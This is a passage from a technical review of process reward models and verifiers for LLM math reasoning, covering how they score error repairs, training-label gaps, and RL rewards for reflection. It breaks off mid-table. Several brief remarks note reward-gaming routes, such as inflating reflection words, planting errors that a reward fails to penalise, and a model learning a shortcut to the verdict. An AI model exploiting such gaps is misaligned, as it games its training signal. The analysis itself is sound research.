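To check whether the two probabilities track real changes, Gan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether individual steps were valid. They collected about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps, covering all four combinations of valid and invalid. Break probabilities were mostly low where valid reasoning stayed valid and much higher where it became invalid. Repair probabilities were generally higher where invalid reasoning became valid than where it stayed invalid. The paper shows these results only as distributions, so it's unclear how often a high repair probability (β) would wrongly indicate a repair.

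The check also leaves out an important comparison. In one of their printed traces, a model correctly counts the four-digit numbers that contain a 2 or a 3. No step contains an error, yet the printed repair probabilities run from 0.84 to 0.91, about as high as the illustrative value for s5. This doesn't contradict the definition, since β describes what a step *would* do if the reasoning were invalid. When the reasoning is almost certainly valid, β hardly affects the score, so training does little to constrain it. But it means that β by itself is a poor detector of repairs. The chance that a step actually made one is

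(1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

For s5 this is 0.78. For the fourth step of the counting solution, it is only 0.005 × 0.887, or 0.004.

The break probability has a similar problem. In another printed solution, about an odd function with period 2, the third step replaces f(3/2) with f(1/2), which gives the wrong sign, and the score drops from 0.992 to 0.104. The fourth step only adds this wrong value to zero, but its break probability is still 0.870. The outputs of both heads seem to depend largely on whether the reasoning so far looks valid, and less on what the latest step changed.

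Rearranging the update formula shows how far this goes:

p_t = β_t + (1 − α_t − β_t) × p_(t−1)

The factor in brackets measures how much the previous score affects the current one. In the illustrative example, it is 0.85 at s4, a step that should leave the earlier error in place, and 0.07 at s5, where a successful repair makes the earlier error irrelevant. In the trained verifier, the median is 0.092, so at a typical step, changing the previous score from 0 to 1 would move the current score by only about 0.09. After two such steps, the effect would be below 0.01. At 8.5% of steps the factor is negative, so a higher score before the step leads to a lower one after it.

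Gan and colleagues interpret this as selective propagation, in which some steps preserve the earlier state and others override it. This describes well what should happen at a repair, but most steps neither break nor repair anything and should leave the state almost unchanged. The trained verifier instead judges most prefixes with little use of the earlier state, much as an ordinary PRM does. A small factor also weakens the outcome signal as it passes back to earlier steps, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.7-point loss from blocking that signal. However, the factors describe the finished verifier, so the signal may have been stronger earlier in training.

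The score can rise without a repair, as the first of two printed examples of recovery shows. A model simplifies 7 ÷ √75. In its fourth step, it writes that it will cancel a common factor of 7, which doesn't exist, but it leaves the expression unchanged. The score falls from 0.987 to 0.399. The fifth step simplifies √75 correctly, and the score rises to 0.802, although there was nothing to repair because no later step used the false remark.

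The second example is closer to a real repair. The solution requires odd values of k whose square is at most 161, and the model's third step wrongly includes 13 and −13. In the fourth step, the model tries both, finds that they give a value of 22, above the limit of 20, and excludes them. The score rises from 0.431 to 0.890. Even here, the model never states that its range for k was wrong.

### Removing the repair probability

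To measure what the repair probability contributes, Gan and colleagues fixed every β at zero during training and testing. The score then becomes the product (1 − α_1) × (1 − α_2) and so on, which cannot rise as steps are added.

In Conditional Reward Modeling, Zhang and colleagues calculate a score S of the same form from each step's chance h(t) of going wrong. For solutions with a right answer, training raises S(T), the score after the last step. For solutions with a wrong answer, one loss lowers S(T) and another trains the verifier to place the failure at the first wrong step. Without the second of these losses, accuracy on MATH-500 when choosing among 128 answers fell from 56.6% to 38.2%.

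When Zhang and colleagues use the verifier in reinforcement learning, each step receives a reward of log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards add up to log S(T). This ties the step rewards to the outcome, but no reward can be above zero. If h is 0.5 at s3, the reward there is −0.69, and s5 can receive at most zero, the same as a routine step.

Gan and colleagues also trained a version of Conditional Reward Modeling on their own mixture of step and outcome labels. The table compares it with their full method and the version without repair. ProcessBench figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, all in percentages.

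| Test | Full method | β fixed at zero | Loss without repair | Conditional Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 74.4 | 73.6 | 0.8 | 73.4 |
| Beam search | 72.2 | 68.9 | 3.3 | 61.8 |
| ProcessBench | 65.8 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 63.2 | 2.2 | 61.1 |

Removing repair made every result worse. Beam search results dropped the most, which makes sense because a search that keeps a bad step needs a way to recognise a continuation that fixes it. But the drops were modest, and Gan and colleagues report one figure per version without a margin of error, so the 0.8-point drop in Best-of-N could be noise.

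Neither of the two weaker verifiers allows recovery, yet Conditional Reward Modeling scored 7 points lower in beam search and 18 points lower on ProcessBench than the version with β fixed at zero. Most of the gap between Conditional Reward Modeling and the full method on these two tests must therefore come from other design differences.

Removing the repair probability lowered performance on ProcessBench by 1.3 points, even though a later repair cannot change the correct response on that benchmark. One likely reason is that small error probabilities accumulate when the score can only fall. If α is 0.03 at every step, a flawless 26-step solution ends at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5 that Gan and colleagues use, and the verifier reports an error that doesn't exist. With β at 0.90, the score settles at 0.97. The repair probability thus lets the score recover from the verifier's false alarms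 as well as from the model's mistakes. None of the four tests separates these two effects, but a test limited to traces with real repairs would.

### Two errors and one repair

Jia and colleagues, whose "weakest link" principle also treats errors as permanent, train their verifier on final answers alone. It estimates the probability e_t that each prefix contains an error, then combines these estimates into one for the whole solution. The combination is a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

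weight of step t ∝ exp(e_t ÷ temperature)

As the temperature rises, the result moves from near the highest e_t towards the plain average. The paper's main experiments use a temperature of 1.

Suppose this verifier gave the divisibility trace the error probabilities implied by the first table: 0.90 at s3, 0.87 at s4 and at most 0.10 at every other step. The weights would be 0.27 for s3, 0.26 for s4 and 0.11 or 0.12 for each of the others. Since the trace ends at the right answer, training lowers the combined estimate, and it pushes down hardest on the estimates for s3 and s4, the two steps that are wrong. Jia and colleagues did not design their main method for such traces.

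The proposed extension, a graph of claims linked by arrows, has not been tested. It would handle repairs by changing what the verifier reads. After each step, the developer would write out the claims still in the graph as an ordinary solution and give it to the existing verifier. After s5, that solution would give the counts as 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, and the total as 47. The verifier would need no training on repairs, because its input would never contain one.

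A graph can also represent a partial repair, which two states cannot. Suppose s1 miscounts the multiples of 3 as 34, so that s3 gives a total of 54. Step s5 then subtracts the 6 double-counted numbers and gets 48. This repairs the double counting but not the miscount. With two states, the reasoning is invalid before and after s5, so the correct β for s5 is close to zero, the same as for s4, which repaired nothing. In the graph, the false total of 54 disappears, while the false count of 34 remains with an arrow leading to 48.

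Now suppose the model adds "Actually, there are 33 multiples of 3" but leaves its answer at 48. The graph shows that 48 still depends on the earlier count of 34, so the model has not updated its answer to reflect the correction. An annotator's list of open mistakes can show which errors remain, but identifying the results the model has to recalculate requires a record of dependencies.

Graphs also distinguish repaired errors from errors that never mattered, which may be much more common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) represents the traces of reasoning models as graphs and checks whether the final answer uses each faulty step. Two language models annotated the traces, and almost 90% of the errors were unused according to either model's annotations. The false remark about cancelling a 7 would be one of these. A two-state verifier must either ignore such an error or mark the reasoning invalid, and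 if it marks the reasoning invalid, its score must later rise without a repair.

It is hard to decide which steps the arrows should connect. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. A language model first looks for errors within each step. The method then looks for "accumulation errors", which are steps that rest on a faulty premise. This separates s3 from a later step that inherits its mistake. But the repair, s5, calculates 53 − 6, and the 53 comes from s3. If an arrow linked s3 to s5, s5 would have a faulty premise, and the method could mark the repair as an accumulation error.

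The graphs in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) would have the same problem, since an arrow means that a step needs an earlier answer as input, and errors spread to every step downstream. Linking s5 to the counts in s1 and s2 would solve this, because 47 is 33 + 20 − 6. But to draw the graph that way, a program must already have identified s5 as a correction of s3, which is a large part of what the verifier is supposed to detect.

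### Gaps in the training labels

The repair probability can be estimated only from labels on steps where the reasoning was invalid before the step. PRM800K has very few such labels because Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), deliberately labelled solutions only up to the first error. This kept labelling costs close to those of judging whole solutions and made it simpler to compare process and outcome supervision.

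In the main phase of the project, the task ended as soon as an annotator marked a step as bad. In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators judged several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from an acceptable one. If every candidate was bad, annotators could write their own step. Neither phase was designed to show what happens when a model continues from its own mistake.

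Gan and colleagues' verifier must therefore have learned about repairs mainly from final answers. If the reasoning is scored as invalid at s3 and the answer is right, the verifier is trained as if some later step repaired the reasoning, but no label identifies which one. Labels that follow Yang and colleagues' propagation and cessation rules would identify that step, because they mark s4 invalid and s5 valid. Training the two heads on such labels would be a natural next experiment, and might produce repair probabilities that are low at s4 and high at s5.

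The other weak point is the outcome label. Gan and colleagues treat the final state as valid whenever the answer is right, but the face mask solution reaches its right answer through a false claim about days. Training on that solution with the label "valid" would lower the break probability of the false claim, or raise the repair probability of a later step that repaired nothing.

How often this happens depends on what counts as an unresolved error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained a mistake:

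| Mistake | Traces | Is "valid" the right label for the final state? |
|---|---|---|
| On an exploratory branch, or explicitly repaired | 8 | yes |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | depends on whether side claims count |
| Numerical or algebraic, but harmless to the conclusion | 7 | doubtful, since the mistake remains |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 | no |

So the label is clearly wrong for 2 of the 24 traces, and arguably for 9 or even 16. The 24 include only flawed traces, so the error rate among all right answers would be lower. The first row is also uncertain, because graders disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

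Smaller models may more often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker because it relies on an automatic score to identify flawed reasoning.

Gan and colleagues reduced the problem through their choice of data. They removed multiple-choice questions, where a model can more easily pick the right option after a mistake. They also started from a collection that had already been filtered with another reward model to keep only high-confidence examples. This filter probably removes some lucky answers. However, if that reward model gives low scores to repaired solutions, as many verifiers do, the filter also removes some of the examples most needed to estimate the repair probability.

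Stricter outcome labels can help. Lightman and colleagues trained some small outcome reward models (ORMs) on labels from checking the final answer, and others on labels from a large PRM that accepted a solution only if it judged every step correct. The PRM-labelled ORMs performed noticeably better, which they attribute to better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. But that rule would reject the six-step divisibility trace along with the face mask solution. To label solutions for a recovery-aware verifier, a judge would have to assess the argument that remains at the end, accepting the divisibility trace's 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 and rejecting the face mask solution's extra day.

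## Training a verifier on whole thinking traces

The thinking traces of reasoning models contain many more repairs than the labelled solutions in PRM800K. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues trained a verifier on complete outputs from DeepSeek-R1, each a thinking trace followed by a final response. Whether such a verifier learns to credit repairs depends on the scores it is trained to predict.

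### How older verifiers handle thinking traces

Zou and colleagues first checked whether existing PRMs could evaluate such traces. They took 1,000 problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had answered, split the traces at blank lines, and averaged the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The scores for the two models overlapped heavily, with DeepSeek-R1 somewhat higher on average. When the PRM scored only the final responses, the scores separated more clearly.

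The overlap does not prove that the PRM misjudged the traces, because nobody had labelled which ones were better. If the two models are about equally good at reasoning, even a perfect verifier would give their traces overlapping scores.

Their second test is more informative. Four PRMs each ranked 59,000 Gemini traces, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000. They compared the results with those from 1,000 random traces and from s1k, a set of 1,000 human-selected examples. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in percent.

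| Who selected the training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (s1k) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |

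None of the four PRMs selected better training data than people did. The largest matched s1k on AIME 2024 but scored lower on the other tests. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B did worse than random choice on every test, though by only one to three problems.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs' training on tidy final responses, whereas thinking traces branch, backtrack and leave some lines of reasoning unfinished. When the 72-billion-parameter PRM ranked examples by their final responses alone, the fine-tuned model solved one more problem on AIME 2024, four more on MATH-500 and three more on GPQA-Diamond. These gains fit their explanation but are too small to establish it. The PRMs may also have given higher scores to easy problems, whose traces contain few errors but may be of little use for training.

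One of their printed traces shows how untidy the material is. The problem asks for the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors in series. The model writes that it "initially" thought of the formula for parallel capacitors, but that formula appears nowhere earlier in the trace. Later it calculates an uncertainty of 4.33 picofarads, tries another method, gets 6, and continues with 6 without mentioning the difference. The trace thus announces a correction to an error it doesn't contain, and replaces a result without announcing it. (The two methods follow different conventions for combining uncertainties, so 4.33 is not necessarily a mistake.)

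### The scores that ReasonFlux-PRM learns

The researchers calculate three scores for each step of a thinking trace:

- **Similarity to the final response.** An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes the step and the corresponding step of the response. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when the texts are about the same thing.
- **Quality.** A judge model such as GPT-4o rates whether the step is sound and makes progress. It sees the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.
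- **Coherence.** This score compares the step with the one before it, and is higher if the two are more alike than the previous step and a set of steps from unrelated traces.

If sim is the similarity between two steps, N the set of unrelated steps and T a temperature, the coherence of step t is

coherence = log [ exp(sim(τ_(t−1), τ_t) ÷ T) ÷ Σ_(s′ in N) exp(sim(τ_(t−1), s′) ÷ T) ]

A softmax combines the three scores r_k into one step reward. It weights each score by its own size, so the highest score counts most:

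step reward = Σ_k w_k × r_k, where w_k = exp(r_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(r_j)

A fourth score, the trajectory reward, covers the whole output. GPT-4o summarises the reasoning as a template, a short list of the strategy's steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then attempts the problem five times by following the template, and the reward is the share of correct answers. This tests whether the strategy works when another model carries it out.

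ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both kinds of reward by minimising

loss = λ_step × (mean squared error on the step rewards) + λ_final × (squared error on the trajectory reward)

The two λ values set the relative weights of the two terms. The paper's introduction gives the training set size as 10,000 outputs, but its appendix describes training on 1,000 outputs from OpenThoughts-114K, a public collection of DeepSeek-R1 outputs. To rank a complete output, the verifier averages the predicted step rewards and adds α times the predicted trajectory reward.

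### Which scores would favour a repair

Zou and colleagues did not test whether these scores reward repairs, but the formulas allow a rough analysis. Suppose the final response to the divisibility problem is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The values below are illustrative, and all three scores are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Step | Similarity | Quality | Coherence | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3: 53 in all | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
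| s4: 53 seems plausible | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| s5: 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.74 |

Similarity to the response favours s5, which contains the same calculation, and counts against s4, which has no counterpart there. Its effect on s3 is less certain. The response does not give 53 as the total, but encoders mostly capture topic, so they could still represent "53 in all" much like "47 in all".

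The quality score is the most likely to get all three steps right, since the judge can compare 53 with the final answer. The coherence score penalizes s5 for rejecting what s4 accepted, but the penalty may be small because the comparison steps come from unrelated traces and s5 is still about multiples.

The softmax weakens the judge's influence. The judge rates s3 at only 0.1, but the step reward is 0.55 because the softmax gives the most weight to the high coherence score. The weights also depend heavily on the temperature. Suppose s2 and s3 have a similarity of 0.7, and s2 has a similarity of 0.2 to each of ten unrelated steps. Without rescaling, the coherence score of s3 is 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1, which gives it 84% of the weight, and −1.8 at a temperature of 1, which gives it 6%.

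A more basic problem is that similarity gives a step a higher score when its error survives than when the model repairs it. In the trace that ends at 53, the final response would also give 53, so s3 would match it closely. Similarity measures whether the model kept a claim, and that claim may be false. The formula also pairs steps by position, which assumes that the trace and the response have the same number of steps. If the response has four steps, s5 and s6 have no counterpart.

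The trajectory reward distinguishes repaired errors from unresolved ones. The prompt for writing templates allows them to include "correcting mistakes", so the template for the six-step trace would probably end with subtracting the multiples of 15. A model that follows it should usually reach 47, while a template that only adds the two counts leads to 53. But the clean solution would earn about the same reward as the repaired one. So would the face mask solution, because "multiply the daily number by the number of days" is a sound strategy and the template would omit the nonsensical statement about two days in a day.

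None of the scores measures whether s5 fixes an error. A step that correctly subtracted the multiples of 15 on the first attempt would score just as well, or higher on coherence. So a verifier that learned these rewards perfectly would credit sound steps after an error, much as the error-cessation rule does, without identifying them as repairs. The verifier also reads the final response before it scores the trace, so it cannot score the reasoning as the model writes it.

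### What the data-selection results show

ReasonFlux-PRM-7B selected better training data than any of the older PRMs. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples it selected, scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025, 84.8% on MATH-500 and 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond. These scores are about six points higher than those from fine-tuning on s1k on three of the tests, and the same on AIME 2025. The paper also reports gains in reinforcement learning and Best-of-N selection.

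It is unclear whether ReasonFlux-PRM and the older PRMs selected from the same traces. According to one appendix, ReasonFlux-PRM selected from OpenThoughts-114K, whose traces come from DeepSeek-R1. According to another, it selected from the same 59,000 Gemini traces as the older PRMs. If the first is right, part of the gain could come from the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini traces. ReasonFlux-PRM also separates DeepSeek-R1 traces from Gemini traces much more clearly than the older PRM did, but it was trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, so its scores may partly reflect their style.

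The only experiment on how the components affect data selection varies α, the weight of the trajectory reward.

| Test | α = 0.1 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

Results are worst on all three tests at α = 0.1, where the step rewards dominate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the trajectory reward, though this evaluation includes only 15 AIME 2025 problems. No single α gives all the headline figures, since the 40.0 on AIME 2024 appears at α = 0.8 and the 84.8 on MATH-500 at α = 1.0. No experiment removes similarity, quality or coherence separately, so we can't tell which of them helped, or whether any helped because of repairs.

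In one printed example, which has an unresolved error, the step scores fall from 0.895 to 0.297 at the mistake and stay low to the end of the trace. In another, which reaches a correct answer, the final response contains the claim that the smallest square in the range 3 to 5 comes from the number "largest in absolute value", given as 3. The score dips to 0.667 there and returns to 0.993 at the next step, although the rest of the response does not correct the claim, so scores can evidently recover without a repair.

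### Verifiers that write out their checks

ReasonFlux-PRM outputs numbers without explaining them. A generative verifier writes out its own check before it judges, so it could in principle note that s3 counted the multiples of 15 twice and that s5 removed them. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built such a verifier, ThinkPRM, as follows:

1. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K and write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step.
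2. They kept a check only if all its labels matched the human ones and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.
3. They fine-tuned reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 of the remaining checks.
4. To score a solution, they let the verifier write its check and then added the question "Is the solution correct?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

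The fine-tuning fixed several faults of untrained judges, which often got stuck in loops, solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or never reached a verdict. ThinkPRM, trained on about 8,000 step labels, scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a conventional PRM trained on 712,000.

ThinkPRM's training data gave it little chance to learn about repairs. The prompt in the first step instructs QwQ to stop once it finds an incorrect step. The 1,000 checks include 514 on incorrect solutions but contain only 625 "incorrect" labels, about 1.2 for each incorrect solution. ThinkPRM therefore learned what to write at a step like s3, but its training data included very few checks that continued to a step like s5.

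Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM judges a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow. They call this "step label interference" but do not measure it. Some of this effect is reasonable, since steps after an error are often wrong. On the six-step trace, though, it would make the verifier more likely to reject s5 and answer "no" at the end. Their mathematics tests used solutions from ordinary instruction-following models, which seldom repair their mistakes, so ThinkPRM's good results there are little evidence of whether it can judge traces that do.

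### Rewarding only the final verdict

Training a model to write good checks usually requires step labels or a stronger model to imitate. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid needing either in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, TIPS, a language model reasons about a solution, labels every step 0 or 1, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

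The training uses GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model assesses the trace ending in 53 four times and correctly predicts in two of those assessments that the answer is wrong. Those two get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5. Every token in an assessment gets the same advantage, including the step labels. If the model got those two right because it found the double counting in s3, training makes it more likely to find such errors.

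Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The table shows F1 on ProcessBench for finding the first error, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for choosing among eight answers.

| Verifier | First error, before | First error, after | Best-of-8, before | Best-of-8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
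| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

After training, the thinking version located first errors better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (78.3) and ThinkPRM-14B (59.1), but not as well as OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9), an older reasoning model used with prompting alone. The thinking version gained 24.9 points at finding errors but only 0.5 points at choosing answers. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.1, so a larger gain was possible.

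The written reasoning seems to be essential. When the researchers had the instruct version output labels without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points. Better problem-solving does not explain the gains, although a model could predict the outcome by solving the problem itself. The instruct version's own accuracy on AIME 2026 stayed at 53.3%, and a copy trained to solve problems instead scored 62.8 on ProcessBench, slightly lower than before.

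Two people with PhD-level training checked 60 of the instruct version's assessments. It located the first error in 47 and explained that error accurately in 38 of those.

The method can fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces improved at both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned a shortcut to the verdict. This may also help explain why ThinkPRM became substantially worse when its developers filtered the training checks by final verdict instead of by step labels, since that comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Another difference is that filtering only gives the model examples to imitate, while reinforcement learning also discourages its unsuccessful checks.

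### Why finding the first error is not enough

Because ProcessBench tests only for first errors, the gains from TIPS do not show that the verifier recognises repairs. But the reward itself treats the six-step trace and the one that ends at 53 differently. On the six-step trace, the correct verdict is that the answer is right, and three assessments are possible:

| What the verifier concludes | Predicted outcome | Reward |
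|---|---|---|
| It misses the error in s3 | right | 1 |
| It finds the error and rejects the answer | wrong | 0 |
| It finds the error and the repair in s5 | right | 1 |

The reward discourages treating every error as final, but a verifier that overlooks a repaired mistake gets the same reward as one that understands the repair. On the trace that ends at 53, a verifier that overlooks the mistake is likely to get no reward. Training on traces with repaired and unrepaired errors would therefore favour a verifier that finds errors and tracks whether they remain, unless it learns to judge the final answer in some other way.

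The theory behind TIPS supports this. Let Z be the verifier's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. If the verdict is wrong with probability P_e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known.

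Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits from the bound. If the step labels determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. Now suppose every trace contains an error and half of the traces recover. First-error labels could then carry no information about the outcome, so the last term would be 1 bit and the bound would be negative, which guarantees nothing. Labels that return to 1 after a repair, as at s5, would again determine most outcomes. So on traces with repairs, the argument for training on outcomes applies much less to first-error labels than to labels that track the current state.

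The output format of TIPS already allows such labels. Under its prompt, the verifier marks a step 0 if it is wrong, unsupported or relies on an earlier wrong step, and s5 need not meet any of these conditions. To choose among answers, the researchers discard solutions that the verifier predicts are wrong, then pick the remaining one with the highest average step label. The repaired trace, labelled 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, would therefore still beat a rival that ends at 53, provided the verifier correctly predicts whether each solution is right.

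The researchers also tested TIPS on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many turns. There, accuracy in finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. The researchers suggest that agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

### Scoring the repair itself

*R2-Write* (2026) comes closer to scoring repairs directly, though in open-ended writing instead of mathematics. Its process evaluation takes the passages where a model reflects on or revises its work and checks whether the identified problem is real, whether the proposed revision fits the grading criteria, and whether the final answer includes that revision. If the second check tested whether the correction is right, s5 in the divisibility trace would pass all three. A version of s5 that counted 7 multiples of 15 would fail the second check, and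 a fake correction that identified the double counting but kept 53 would fail the third.

Qwen3-8B scored substantially higher on this evaluation when its training included a process reward, and its thinking was 20% shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The evaluation is called ProcessBench but is unrelated to the first-error benchmark of the same name.

The timing of corrections may also be useful. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) labelled how severely Qwen3-8B backtracked in each segment of 6,000 traces on AIME problems. Early, isolated repairs were often compatible with correct reasoning, while traces with wrong answers more often contained serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. They used this pattern to decide when to stop a trace early, which worked better than a fixed length limit at shallow and intermediate depths.

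A verifier could use the link between late backtracking and wrong answers as one input, but this link doesn't show whether a particular correction is right, and hard problems may cause both. A rule that penalised late backtracking would also penalise the divisibility trace, whose only correction comes in the fifth of six steps.

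## Rewarding effective reflection in reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a scorer that recognises repairs to reward the model that writes the reasoning during training. An outcome-only reward credits s3 as much as s5, so several groups have tried to reward the reflection itself. The crudest design counts words such as "wait", while the most elaborate have a judge model rate what each reflection achieved.

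### Counting reflection words

In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a reasoning model write less. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adding a length reward that favours the shorter answers in each group. The model then largely stopped checking its work on easy problems. On GSM8K, it went from using a reflection word about every 105 tokens to using one every 814, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

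To prevent this, they count four words ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but") and treat words that occur close together as one. Let D be the number of these words divided by the number of tokens, and let D_0.2 be the density that a fifth of the training responses fall below. Then

reflection reward = min(0, D ÷ D_0.2 − 1)

If D_0.2 is one word per 200 tokens, a response with one per 400 gets −0.5 and a response with none gets −1. Any density above D_0.2 gets 0, so the model cannot increase its reward further by writing "wait" more often.

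Deng and colleagues also changed the length reward so that wrong answers earn nothing for being short. With both changes, the model averaged 82.1% on five sets of mathematics problems and used 28% fewer tokens than before training. GRPO averaged 76.9% with the original length reward and 81.2% with no length reward.

The penalty is large compared with the rewards. A right answer earns 1, and the shortest right answer in a group earns another 1. If that answer contains no reflection word, it loses 1 and scores the same as the longest right answer. A clean solution to the divisibility problem could therefore lose its whole length bonus because there was nothing to reconsider.

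The count also doesn't measure what the reflection did. If s4 began "Wait, let me check" and the trace ended at 53, the count would be one, the same as for the six-step trace. The reward is useful for keeping a minimum amount of reflection while another reward pushes the length down, but it does not train the model to repair errors.

### Rewarding a rise in the likelihood of the reference answer

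Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, keep a list of reflection phrases but also test whether the reflection helped. They work mainly on creative writing, where no rule can mark a response right or wrong, and each prompt comes with a reference response, y_ref. After every step of the thinking, they compute how likely the reference has become:

L_j = log P(y_ref | p, τ_1 … τ_j)

A step counts as productive reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and L_j is higher than L_(j−1). The reflection reward is then

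reflection reward = tanh(number of productive reflections ÷ temperature)

The tanh function flattens as the number of productive reflections grows. At a temperature of 2, one productive reflection earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and three earn 0.91. Long chains of reflection therefore add little extra reward. A second reward ranks the complete responses in a group by how likely each makes the reference, and the total is a weighted average of the two rewards.

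OPERA uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward for mathematics, but the divisibility problem can still illustrate what the test detects. If the reference answer is 47, its likelihood might rise from 0.1 after s4 to 0.95 after s5, so s5 counts as effective reflection. Adding "wait" to s4 would not make s4 count, because accepting 53 does not make 47 more likely.

However, the test ignores the size of the rise. A change from 0.300 to 0.301 counts as much as the change at s5, so a reflection that achieves nothing could still count about half the time through random fluctuation. A reflection also counts if it makes the model more confident in an answer that was already right. This part of the reward does not penalize the fall in likelihood at s3, so a model could still plant errors.

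Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score rose from 18.5 to 41.0 with OPERA, but this includes the effect of fine-tuning on 20,000 synthetic traces before reinforcement learning. Language models scored the writing benchmarks, although the motivation for OPERA was that such judges are unreliable.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

An earlier approach compares whole attempts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, in which a model answers a problem and then tries again. If r_1 and r_2 are the rewards for the two answers, the second attempt earns an extra

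bonus = α × (r_2 − r_1)

The model earns a bonus of α for changing the wrong answer, 53, to the correct one, 47, and loses α for the reverse change. Repeating either answer earns no bonus. Without such a bonus, a model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. But the model can earn the bonus only when its first answer is wrong. In a preliminary stage, SCoRe trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write.

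*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's checks separately from its attempts. The model checks each attempt, stopping if it accepts the answer and trying again if it rejects it.

Ma and colleagues first teach the model this format by fine-tuning it on examples. Each example contains up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that rejects it, and then a correct attempt with a check that accepts it. Harder problems get longer examples. The model learns to produce the checks and the final attempt, but not the wrong attempts.

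They also prefer checks that test the answer without solving the problem again. In one of their examples, the model must find a number given that 27 increased by twice that number is 39, and it answers 6. The check substitutes 6 and confirms that 27 + 12 = 39.

In the process-level version of their reinforcement learning, each attempt receives +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check is scored the same way on its verdict. The advantage of each action is its reward minus the average reward for actions that follow the same sequence of earlier rewards. The full formula also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The table shows the divisibility trace in this format, with invented averages.

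| Action | Reward | Average for comparable actions | Advantage |
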